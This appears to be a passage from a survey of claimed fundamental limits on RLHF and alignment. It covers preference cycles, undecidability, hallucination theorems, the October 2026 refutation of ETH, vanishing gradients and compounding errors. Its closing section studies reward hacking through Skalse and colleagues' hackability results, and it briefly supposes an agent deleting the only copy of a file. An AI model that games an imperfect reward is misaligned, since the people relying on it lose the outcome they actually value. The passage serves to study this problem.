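One can test these views by asking whether another method would do better with the same feedback. One would for near-duplicates, broken unanimity and the largest distortions, so these problems come from how developers usually fit and use a single score. Much of this can be fixed within RLHF as Casper and colleagues define it, because reweighted comparisons, ratings, ranges of scores and separate reward models for different groups all keep a reward model. Representing a cycle requires giving up scores altogether, so the inability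 to represent cycles is a fundamental limitation of RLHF in the strict sense, though there is little evidence yet that it causes much harm.

Casper and colleagues are right about the disagreement behind the cycle. Even if a human expert wrote the answer by hand, two of the three people would prefer a different one. Nash learning replaces the single answer with a lottery, but each person still gets their first choice only a third of the time. Better data wouldn't help, because the example already assumes complete knowledge of everyone's ranking. Even if we knew how strongly people feel, we would still have to choose a standard for combining their preferences. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but a rule that multiplies people's benefits together favours the first answer.

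Giving each person a separate model avoids this choice only when the answers one person gets don't affect anyone else. A chatbot can be brief with one user and thorough with another, but it can't satisfy both a user who wants help finding a stranger's home address and the stranger, who wants it to refuse.

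## Proofs about computation: undecidable and intractable problems

Even if people settled their disagreements and a developer could state exactly what an AI system should do, it might be impossible to check whether a particular system does it, or finding one that does might take too long. Computer scientists have proofs of both kinds, and several papers apply them to AI. Some of these proofs are unconditional, but others rest on unproved hypotheses, and in October 2026 some of the best known of these hypotheses turned out to be false.

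### Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property that depends only on how a program responds to its inputs, and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which shows that a perfect checker would also solve Turing's problem. Take any program $M$ and input $w$, and write a new assistant that handles every request in two steps. It first runs $M$ on $w$ and ignores the result. If that run ever finishes, it answers the request exactly as some known harmful assistant would. If $M$ never stops on $w$, the new assistant never answers anybody and does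 no harm. It is therefore harmful exactly when $M$ stops on $w$, so a perfect detector of harmful assistants would reveal whether $M$ stops. Since no procedure can do that for every $M$ and $w$, no such detector exists. (Anyone who counts permanent silence as misaligned can use a well-behaved assistant instead of the harmful one.)

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) conclude in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that nobody can decide for every AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard. This is correct, but it only rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every possible program. A developer needs an answer about one system, and can use a checker that sometimes returns "cannot tell". Many compilers already work this way. They reject any program they cannot verify to be free of certain errors, including some that would have run without those errors.

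Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, adds that Rice's theorem does not in general settle whether one can decide if a machine has a given trait. For example, the theorem does not cover whether a program sends an email within a thousand steps of receiving a particular request, which one can find out by running the program for a thousand steps.

A language model with fixed weights and limits on the length of its input and output always stops, so it is not an arbitrary program. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of 1,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ possible prompts. A developer could in principle try them all, but no computer could ever finish, so the obstacle is the size of the search rather than undecidability.

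### Building only what one can check

Nobody can sort all possible programs into aligned and misaligned, but Melo and colleagues propose that developers build systems only from a finite set of operations already proved aligned. Developers could then build an unlimited number of systems with the same guarantee. Melo and colleagues therefore want alignment to come from a system's architecture, and the standard for acceptable behaviour to require that the system always stops.

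This works only if combining aligned operations always produces an aligned system. Reading a private file and sending an email can each be harmless, but a system that does one after the other may leak the file. Even if every system is required to stop, checking alignment can still be undecidable. For example, an assistant could respond to a request of length $n$ by running $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps and misbehaving if $M$ has finished by then. This assistant always stops, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves requires solving the halting problem. The developer therefore also has to limit the length of requests or restrict what the operations can do.

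Nobody has a set of provably aligned operations from which a capable chatbot could be built, and a proof would need an exact definition of alignment. RLHF does not come with a proof of alignment, since it adjusts billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody has worked out. The same is true of every other way of training a large neural network, so Rice's theorem gives no reason to replace RLHF with another training method.

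### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible falsehood. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) defines hallucination more broadly, as any mismatch between the model's output and the output of a computable function that gives the right answers. The paper proves that no language model can learn all computable functions, so every model used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

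Results of this type usually come from a diagonal argument. We can number all the models that a training method could produce, and number the possible questions in the same way. We can then define a set of right answers in which the answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong at least once. The argument does not depend on how language models work, so it also applies to any other kind of computer program. A hallucination here means any answer that does not match the right one, so even "I don't know" is a hallucination.

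The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model is wrong. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that mistakes can be made rare. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all of the infinitely many others makes a mistake about once in a million requests.

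*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes a more informative claim, because it predicts how often models hallucinate. The paper calls a model calibrated if the statements it assigns any given probability make up, together, the same share of its output as of real text. Suppose that real text consists of statements about people's birthdays, and that 20% of them concern birthdays that never appeared in training. A model that only repeated birthdays from its training data would give those statements zero probability, so it would not be calibrated. A calibrated model has to produce unseen birthdays about 20% of the time. Its training data doesn't show which dates are right, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% is false.

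*Innovation* (2026) restates the result that a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the missing mass, the share of real text made up of facts absent from the training data. The result assumes that true statements are rare among the possible ones and that every unseen statement is about equally likely to be true. Birthdays fit the second assumption because they follow no pattern, but arithmetic doesn't, since a model that has never seen 317 + 486 = 803 may still be able to work it out.

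Calibration is a reasonable goal for a model that imitates text, but most users want correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to models that respond to prompts, and shows that the usual training objectives would lead to errors even if the training data contained none. However, a program that looks up answers in a verified list and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem does not cover this program because it imitates real text too poorly to be calibrated.

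Whether a model learns to abstain depends on how people score its answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing raises the expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 75% likely to be right. Developers can build such a penalty into a reward model, which makes this part of the problem tractable within RLHF. They still need a model that can detect when its answer is likely to be wrong, and a model that abstains too often isn't very useful.

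### 3-SAT and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Researchers have few unconditional proofs that a problem is intractable. They usually prove conditional lower bounds, which show that a problem is hard if some other problem is hard.

That other problem is often 3-SAT. It starts from a list of clauses, each giving values for three true-or-false variables, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_5$ is true". The question is whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments for $n$ variables takes about $2^n$ steps. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) explains that an algorithm from 1985 needs only about $1.618^n$. For 100 variables, this reduces the number of steps from about $10^{30}$ to $10^{21}$, but each extra variable still multiplies the number of steps by about 1.618.

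In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that this is unavoidable. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) states that for some number $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps in the worst case. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) concerns $k$-SAT, in which clauses can contain up to $k$ variables, and states that for every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is some $k$ for which $k$-SAT cannot be solved in $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ steps. Known algorithms were consistent with SETH. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, gives the best known time for $k$-SAT as about $2^{n-n/k}$, which is $2^{0.67n}$ for $k=3$ but $2^{0.99n}$ for $k=100$.

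### A proof against faster transformers

Researchers have also used these hypotheses to prove limits on machine learning. A transformer compares every token in its input with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples this part of the work. Newer designs such as Mamba avoid these comparisons and take time almost proportional to the length. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, argue that all such designs must fail at some tasks that a transformer can do. One such task is to find the two least similar documents among $n$, where each document is a list of keywords.

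They assume SETH, and a standard reduction shows why it matters. The reduction splits the $n$ variables of a $k$-SAT formula into two halves, each with $N = 2^{n/2}$ possible assignments. It turns each assignment into a "document" whose keywords are the clauses that the assignment fails to satisfy. Two assignments, one to each half, together satisfy the formula exactly when their documents share no keyword. Comparing every such pair of documents takes about $N^2 = 2^n$ steps. A method that found a pair with no shared keyword in only $N^{1.9}$ steps would solve the formula in $2^{0.95n}$ steps, and if it worked for every $k$, SETH would be false.

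Alman and Yu conclude that no subquadratic method can solve the task once the input is large enough. This result assumes SETH, which is unproven. They also prove, without assuming any hypothesis, that a single attention unit, the part of a transformer that makes the comparisons, can tell whether any two documents have a similarity below a given threshold.

### The refutation

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For every fixed $k$, the new algorithm solves $k$-SAT in a time of

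$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)},$$

apart from a factor that grows only polynomially. The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so the time eventually falls below $2^{cn}$ for every $c > 0$. This refutes ETH and SETH together. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that a Claude model had found a similar algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies had their results checked with the proof checker Lean, and a month later Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported a simpler refutation.

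Two similar hypotheses were refuted in the same month as ETH. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents faster algorithms for two problems on which many hardness proofs relied. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network.

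| Problem | Time thought necessary | Time achieved in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-SAT | $2^{cn}$ for some $c>0$ | $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ |
| Three numbers with sum zero | About $n^2$ | $n^{1.9992}$ |
| All shortest routes | About $n^3$ | $n^{2.9995}$ |

Alman and Yu's derivation is still valid, but it no longer establishes its conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, since a false hypothesis can have true consequences, as Fortnow notes. The reduction turns a fast method for documents into a fast method for $k$-SAT, but nobody can do the reverse, so the failure of SETH doesn't show that a subquadratic model can find the least similar documents. One could recover the result by assuming directly that finding two documents without a common keyword takes quadratic time, but SETH was much of the reason for believing that.

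### A limit that fell only in theory

OpenAI's algorithm that refutes ETH will not help anyone solve a real formula, because it is exhaustive search on every formula that could fit in a computer's memory. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80.

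The formula for the running time suggests as much. Even if the constant hidden in the $O$ were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent for a million variables would be $0.97n$, hardly better than exhaustive search. It would fall to $0.66n$ at $2^{100}$ variables and $0.13n$ at $2^{10000}$. The saving on the three-numbers problem is similarly small. Ignoring constant factors, the new method is about 1% faster for a million numbers and becomes twice as fast only at $2^{1250}$ numbers.

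Szeider's threshold applies to one algorithm, and a later one might be useful at realistic sizes. But Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, the method behind practical solvers. ETH was never a reliable guide to practice because it concerned only the worst formulas of each size. Even when almost everyone believed it, practical solvers routinely handled industrial formulas with many thousands of variables.

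The episode also shows how much confidence an unproved hypothesis deserves. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that nobody could be completely confident in SETH, but that a disproof was unlikely in the near future. The complexity theorist Ryan Williams published a 20% probability that P = NP, which would mean that 3-SAT can be solved in polynomial time (Computational Complexity, 2018). Since ETH implies that P and NP differ, anyone who accepted that estimate could give ETH a probability of at most 80%. Fortnow thought 20% was far too high. P versus NP is still open, but the more cautious view of what algorithms might achieve looks better now.

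Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing all three hypotheses about two years before they were refuted, and published them in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). His main reason was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. For P ≠ NP he also had the reason that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP, but he had nothing comparable for the three hypotheses. He now suggests weaker replacements, for example that 3-SAT takes at least $2^{n^c}$ steps for some $c$ between 0 and 1, and jokes that AI may soon refute those as well.

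### The alignment trilemma

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, claim an exponential limit on RLHF itself. They call it the alignment trilemma, because they argue that no RLHF system can meet all three of these goals:

- Representativeness: the value that the system estimates people get from a policy, on average over the population, is within $\varepsilon$ of the true average.
- Tractability: the amounts of data and computation grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.
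- Robustness: when something disturbs the system, such as an attack or a change of conditions, the policy's average value stays above a set minimum with probability at least $1-\delta$.

They state that representativeness and robustness together require a number of operations of at least the order of

$$\frac{\kappa\, 2^{d_{\text{context}}}}{\varepsilon^2\, n\, \delta},$$

where $d_{\text{context}}$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The paper says that it proves this bound, but it contains no derivation, and it does not define $\kappa$. Elsewhere it uses $n$ for the size of the population. If $n$ has the same meaning here, then serving more people makes the task easier, which is the opposite of what the paper argues.

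The definitions are much less demanding than the exponential bound suggests. If values lie between 0 and 1, asking about 18,500 randomly chosen people is enough to estimate the average value of a given policy to within 0.01, with 95% confidence, whatever the size of the population. Robustness, as defined, is also a probability that one can estimate by sampling. If a policy passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate is very probably below 0.1%. The exponential bound therefore has to come from some stronger requirement, although these checks don't help anyone find a good policy.

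One candidate is the problem of finding the most damaging disturbance. Sahoo and colleagues describe an ideal policy that does as well as possible under this disturbance, and note that finding it is NP-hard in general. If P ≠ NP, this implies that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm, but not that it takes $2^{d}$ operations. That conclusion needs a further hypothesis of the same kind as ETH, and Sahoo and colleagues don't name one.

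The other candidate is the number of situations. A situation with 50 yes-or-no features has $2^{50}$ possible combinations, about a quadrillion. If what people want in one combination revealed nothing about what they want in any other, a developer would have to ask about each one separately. This bound would not depend on any unproved hypothesis, and it would apply to every method that learns from feedback, not just RLHF.

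Real preferences can't be like that. An 80-year life lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so nobody has time to form a quadrillion separate opinions. People judge new situations by what they have in common with familiar ones. If each feature made an answer better or worse by a fixed amount, 51 numbers would describe someone's preferences in all $2^{50}$ situations. If every pair of features could also interact, it would take 1,276. The success of RLHF also suggests that preferences in different situations are related. Sahoo and colleagues themselves say that developers train on 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, which would be useless if situations had nothing in common.

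This doesn't prove that preferences are easy to learn. A single detail can reverse a judgement, as when a drug that helps most patients is dangerous for someone with a particular allergy. Some rules, such as parity, also have short descriptions but are hard for gradient descent to find. The amount of data needed therefore depends on how many exceptions like the allergy there are and whether training finds them. A developer could measure this by training reward models on some combinations of features and testing them on others.

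Sahoo and colleagues suggest several ways around the limit they describe. Developers could aim to represent about 30 core values instead of every cultural preference, defend against 100 realistic scenarios instead of all possible ones, or ask people only about cases where the model is uncertain. They concede that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the costs. They call the current failures of RLHF "computational necessities", yet estimate that today's systems have "vast room for improvement before hitting theoretical limits". If that estimate is right, the trilemma cannot be causing those failures.

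## Simplified models of training, tested by experiment: vanishing gradients

An argument about a limitation is more informative when it starts from how a system learns, which the argument for the trilemma's exponential bound did not. Researchers write down a simplified model of training, work out what must happen in it, and compare the result with real networks. The best-known example is the vanishing gradient problem, which in the 1990s seemed to show that gradient descent could barely teach a neural network to remember anything for more than about ten steps. The calculation was correct, and it also showed what to change.

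### The error signal on its way back

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time. At each step, its hidden units receive the current item and their own outputs from the previous step. This lets the network carry information forward, so it can store the subject of a sentence until the verb arrives. Training treats each time step as a layer of a deep network in which all the layers share the same weights. Backpropagation then runs from the last step to the first, a procedure called backpropagation through time.

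Take a single unit that feeds back to itself through a weight $w$. If $z(t)$ is its total input at step $t$, its output is $\sigma(z(t))$. The rule for hidden units in the perceptron section gives the error signal one step earlier:

$$\delta(t-1) = \sigma'(z(t-1))\; w\; \delta(t).$$

Applying the rule $q$ times gives

$$\delta(t-q) = \left[\prod_{m=1}^{q} \sigma'(z(t-m))\; w\right]\delta(t).$$

Each step back therefore multiplies the signal by a derivative times a weight. Hochreiter first made this analysis in a 1991 diploma thesis and sets it out in *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*.

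The derivative of the logistic function is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, which is at most 0.25. With a weight of 2, each step multiplies the signal by at most 0.5, so at most about 0.001 of it remains after ten steps and about $10^{-30}$ after a hundred. Since weights change in proportion to the signal, the network learns from recent inputs but learns almost nothing from much earlier ones.

In a network with $n$ units, the signal travels back along many paths, and the contributions add up. Hochreiter proved that the total still shrinks exponentially if every weight is smaller than $4/n$ in absolute value. Networks often meet this condition when training starts. Initial weights between −0.2 and 0.2, which he used in some experiments, satisfy it in any network of fewer than 20 units.

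Larger weights can make the gradient vanish faster, because they push the unit towards the flat ends of the logistic curve, where the derivative is tiny. With a weight of 2 and no other input, the unit settles at an output of 0.84, and each step multiplies the signal by 0.26. With a weight of 8, it settles at 0.9997, and the factor drops to 0.003. If the unit stays on the steep part of the curve, large weights can instead make the gradient explode. A factor of 1.5 per step multiplies the signal by about $4\times10^{17}$ over a hundred steps, which causes large, erratic changes in the weights.

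Raising the learning rate doesn't help either, because it scales every contribution equally. If the signal from ten steps back is a thousandth the size of the latest one, it stays a thousandth the size. A learning rate high enough to make the old signal matter would make the response to recent inputs a thousand times too strong.

### Robust memory or trainable memory

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, argued that the problem extends beyond one choice of unit. They wanted a network to store information for any length of time, resist noise, and learn in reasonable time. They proved that a network that meets the first two requirements in a certain way will fail the third.

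The network in their proof stores a bit by settling near one of several stable states, called hyperbolic attractors, much as a ball comes to rest in one of two bowls. If noise nudges the state, the network pulls it back, so small differences shrink at every step. The gradient shrinks too, because it measures how much a small early difference affects the later state. If differences grow instead, the gradient doesn't vanish, but noise can push the state towards the wrong attractor.

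Their smallest test used one unit with the tanh function, an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the weight of its self-connection is above 1, the unit has two stable outputs and can store one bit. At a weight of 1.25, the starting value in one set of their runs, the stable outputs are about ±0.71, and each step cuts a small disturbance to 62% of its size. After 17 steps, only 0.03% of it is left. Raising the weight to 2 makes the memory more robust but harder to train, because each step then cuts a disturbance to 17% of its size. In their simulations, the first three inputs determined the class of a sequence and the rest were noise. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small, and it became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer.

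Bengio and colleagues concluded that gradient descent becomes increasingly inefficient as the delay grows, but they did not claim that training a recurrent network on a given task is impossible. In some of their problems, starting with short sequences quickly brought the weights into the right region. They left open whether the same dilemma arises for chaotic attractors. Simulated annealing, which tries random changes without using gradients, handled all their test problems but took about ten times as much training as the other methods.

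### A factor of exactly one

Hochreiter's formula contains its own escape condition. The signal neither vanishes nor explodes if

$$\sigma'(z(t))\,w = 1$$

at every step, with some other function in place of $\sigma$ if necessary. The logistic function cannot meet this condition at all input levels, but a linear unit with a self-connection of 1 can. Its output stays the same from step to step unless something new comes in, and an error signal passes back through it unchanged.

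Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, built a network around such units, now known as an LSTM. A bare linear unit learns badly, because the same incoming weight has to let in the inputs worth storing and keep out all the others. They therefore added gates, which are small units with outputs between 0 and 1 that multiply whatever passes through them. The stored value $s$ follows

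$$s(t) = s(t-1) + i(t)\,g(t),$$

where $g(t)$ is the new content and $i(t)$ is the input gate. While the gate is closed, the value stays as it is. A second gate controls when the rest of the network can read it.

This design also avoids the dilemma that Bengio and colleagues identified. Their theorem covers memories that resist noise by pulling the state back. An LSTM cell has no such pull and uses a closed gate to keep noise out.

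In one experiment, the network received either x or y, then a fixed sequence of other symbols, and had to repeat the first symbol at the end. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber compared LSTM with backpropagation through time, real-time recurrent learning (another way of following the same gradient), and a "chunker" that compresses the predictable parts of a sequence.

| Method | Delay in steps | Successful runs | Training sequences needed |
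|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 22–78% | 254,000–1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 0% | No success in 5 million |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 100 | 0% | No success in 5 million |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 0% | No success in 5 million |
| Chunker | 100 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 100% | 5,040 |

The results fit the analysis in detail. At a delay of 4, raising the learning rate from 1 to 10 reduced the success rate from 78% to 22%, and no rate in that range worked at a delay of 10. When random symbols replaced the fixed run, the chunker failed too, since it had nothing predictable to compress. LSTM still succeeded every time. In a harder version, LSTM learned a delay of 50 steps from 30,000 sequences and a delay of 1,000 steps from 49,000, so a twentyfold increase in delay took only 1.6 times as much training. (The number of different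 distracting symbols grew with the delay. With only 50 of them at a delay of 1,000, the network needed 203,000 sequences.)

LSTM's inventors, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, chose these artificial tasks themselves, but they also exposed a weakness in earlier tests. Guessing weights at random solved several published benchmarks, including one from Bengio and colleagues, faster than any of the methods designed for them. A task can therefore be easy even if gradient descent fails on it. For this reason, the two used tasks that need many weights or very precise ones, where guessing is infeasible.

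They also reported that LSTM failed on 500-step parity, and that its efficient version struggles to compute the exclusive-or of two inputs far apart in a noisy sequence. Storing only one of the two inputs doesn't reduce the error, so training has no partial solution to build on. Parity posed the same obstacle for ordinary networks, and a constant error signal doesn't remove it.

### Later ways to keep the signal alive

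Most later remedies also work by keeping the factor close to 1. A rectified linear unit passes on positive inputs unchanged and outputs zero otherwise, so its derivative is 1 when its input is positive. If its self-connection also starts at 1, the signal keeps its size at the start of training. Simple recurrent networks with this initialisation performed about as well as standard LSTMs on several benchmarks.

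In *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012) used gradient clipping to control exploding gradients, scaling the gradient down whenever its length exceeded a threshold. To counter vanishing gradients, they added a penalty to the training objective for any step at which the error signal changed size. They tested both methods on a task in which the network has to report the order of two symbols that occur far apart. Neither ordinary gradient descent nor gradient descent with clipping solved the task for sequences longer than 20 steps. When they used both clipping and the penalty, every run succeeded for sequences of up to 200 steps, and a trained network could handle sequences up to twice as long as any in its training.

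The penalty rewarded the network for preserving the signal but did not change its design. With the penalty, gradient descent could teach a conventional recurrent network to remember for 200 steps. Vanishing gradients were therefore a tractable problem for recurrent networks trained by gradient descent. Someone who defined the method as logistic units with small weights could still call the limitation fundamental, because gradients provably decay exponentially in those networks.

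The penalty made less difference on ordinary data. When Pascanu and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character of English text, clipping reduced the test error from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character, and adding the penalty reduced it only to 1.41. The penalty helped more when the network predicted the fifth character ahead (3.74 bits instead of 3.89). Gradients vanished in both tasks, but this mattered less for predicting the next character, which depends mostly on recent ones.

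Bengio and colleagues had pointed out that the same calculation applies to deep networks without recurrence, with layers in place of time steps. Residual connections, which became widely used after 2015, add a layer's input to its output. If a layer computes $F(x)$, the network passes on $x + F(x)$, and the factor for that layer is $1 + F'(x)$. Suppose $F'(x)$ is 0.01 in each of 100 layers. Without residual connections the signal shrinks to $10^{-200}$ of its size, and with them it grows by a factor of 2.7.

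Attention in a transformer shortens the error signal's path instead. A token can draw directly on one that came a thousand positions earlier, so the error signal reaches the earlier token without passing through the positions between them. Attention also makes computation grow quadratically with input length, which is the growth that Alman and Yu studied. Transformers have residual connections too, so the networks that RLHF trains rely on both ways of avoiding vanishing gradients.

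### What remained once the signal survived

Zucchet and Orvieto (2024), in *Recurrent neural networks*, found a difficulty in learning long-term dependencies that remains even when a recurrent network's gradients neither vanish nor explode. They call it the curse of memory. For years most researchers had assumed that fixing the gradients would be enough. A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. The longer it remembers, the more past steps contribute to its current state, and the more a small change in a weight alters that state.

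They worked this out for a linear unit that follows $h_{t+1} = \lambda h_t + x_{t+1}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of its memory that it keeps at each step. If the inputs are independent with variance 1, the average squared sensitivity of the state to $\lambda$ is

$$\frac{1+\lambda^2}{(1-\lambda^2)^3}.$$

At $\lambda = 0.9$, which gives a memory of about 10 steps, the typical sensitivity (the square root of this expression) is 16. At $\lambda = 0.99$, which gives a memory of about 100 steps, it is 501. The gradient has not exploded in Hochreiter's sense, because the factor per step is still below 1. But gradient descent has to take very small steps, because a slight error in $\lambda$ changes the output a great deal. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2019) had described a related trade-off, in which networks with a smooth, easily optimized training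 objective have trouble retaining long-term information.

Zucchet and Orvieto then trained networks to imitate other networks that had long memories. An ordinary linear recurrent network did much worse than a newer design with a tenth as many parameters. To find out why, they turned the first design into the second by changing one feature at a time. Most of the gain came from splitting the memory into small blocks that did not feed into one another. This confines the extreme sensitivity to a few weights, so common training algorithms can take small steps for those weights and larger ones for the rest.

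LSTMs have some of the same protection. Later versions have a forget gate that serves as $\lambda$, and the gate's S-shaped function reduces the sensitivity. LSTMs may therefore work partly for a reason that played no role in their design. Zucchet and Orvieto's theory assumes linear units that do not feed into one another, but they found that it closely approximated one type of gated network at the start of training.

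*Revisiting the problem of learning long-term dependencies in recurrent neural networks* challenges the standard account even more directly. It reports an experiment with more than 40,000 networks, and its evidence contradicts the belief that networks learn long-term dependencies poorly whenever gradients vanish or explode during training.

That finding does not contradict Hochreiter's algebra. The formula gives the size of the signal for a particular set of weights, and it correctly implied that larger weights and faster learning would not fix the old networks. But weights change during training, and a weak signal may still be enough to improve them. That depends on the task, the starting point and the training algorithm, so only experiments can settle it. Experiments also revealed a second obstacle behind the first.

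### Errors that compound token by token

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, made an informal argument of the same shape in talks from 2023 onwards. A language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. Then an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

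If $e$ is 0.001, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that nobody could fix this without a major redesign.

Both arguments multiply many numbers below 1, but Hochreiter calculated his from the network's equations, while LeCun assumed a value for $e$. Even if LeCun's formula were exact, it would only show how small $e$ has to be. A model with a tenth of the error rate could write about ten times as much with the same chance of success, and nothing in the argument implies that $e$ will stop falling.

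The formula also assumes that errors are independent. At an error rate of 0.001 per token, a 1,000-token answer contains one error on average. If one answer in ten contains ten errors and the others contain none, 90% of answers are correct, compared with 37% if errors are independent. Such clustering is likely when most errors follow from misreading the question.

The assumption that matters most is that the model can never recover. Suppose that a text that has gone wrong has a 1% chance per token of getting back on course, because the model notices a contradiction or runs its code and sees it fail. With $e$ still at 0.001, the text is on course about 91% of the time, however long it grows:

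$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.001} \approx 0.91.$$

An agent that has deleted the only copy of a file cannot recover it by writing more tokens, so LeCun's formula fits irreversible actions better than it fits reasoning.

Evidence on long tasks counts against the general claim. If every extra token only added risk, a chain of thought should make answers worse. In the experiments on composing long series of permutations, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was more demanding, because one wrong step can invalidate a proof. Any mistakes the AI models made did not prevent a correct result. This success refutes the claim that long work must fail, but it doesn't show that long work is reliable, because many other attempts may have failed.

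Measuring success at several task lengths would test the formula. By the formula, a model that completes 80% of 1,000-token tasks should complete 64% of equally difficult tasks at 2,000 tokens and 11% at 10,000. If its success rate falls more slowly than that, its errors cluster or it corrects some of them. Checking where the failed attempts went wrong would show which.

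## Theory and measurement of optimising an imperfect reward

Both theorems and measurements support the argument that an imperfect reward leads to reward hacking, unlike LeCun's argument about compounding errors. People who make this argument may mean that more training could lower the true reward, that it eventually must, or that it does so at the amounts of training developers use. Casper and colleagues call reward hacking fundamental because it remains possible while the reward model is imperfect, which is the weakest of these claims and almost always true. Whether the true reward must fall depends on the kind of imperfection, and only measurement can show how soon it falls.

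### Almost every proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would value the two clean rooms more. If the owner rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, switching to a choice of rooms that earns more never leaves fewer rooms clean, so this proxy looks safe.

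The proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic gets a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the kitchen, and cleaning the attic nine times in ten, gets an average proxy reward of 0.9 and an average true reward of 1.9. The proxy therefore ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent can use any policy, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The proof is short for agents that can pick a policy at random at the start and then stick to it. If the proxy is unhackable, some policy is best by both measures and some policy is worst by both. Mixing these two in different proportions gives every value in between on each measure. Any other policy therefore matches one mixture in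 true value and one in proxy value. If those were different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one measure and lose to it on the other, which would make the proxy hackable. They must therefore be the same mixture, so both measures rank all policies alike.

It does not help to consider only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. With a finite list of policies, however, some unhackable proxy always differs from the true reward in a non-trivial way, but it is hard to find. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the owner can safely reward each of them equally. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, equal rewards make the attic and bedroom together look better than the kitchen alone, although they are worth only 2.5. The owner would therefore have to know the true values fairly well to tell whether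 the proxy was safe.

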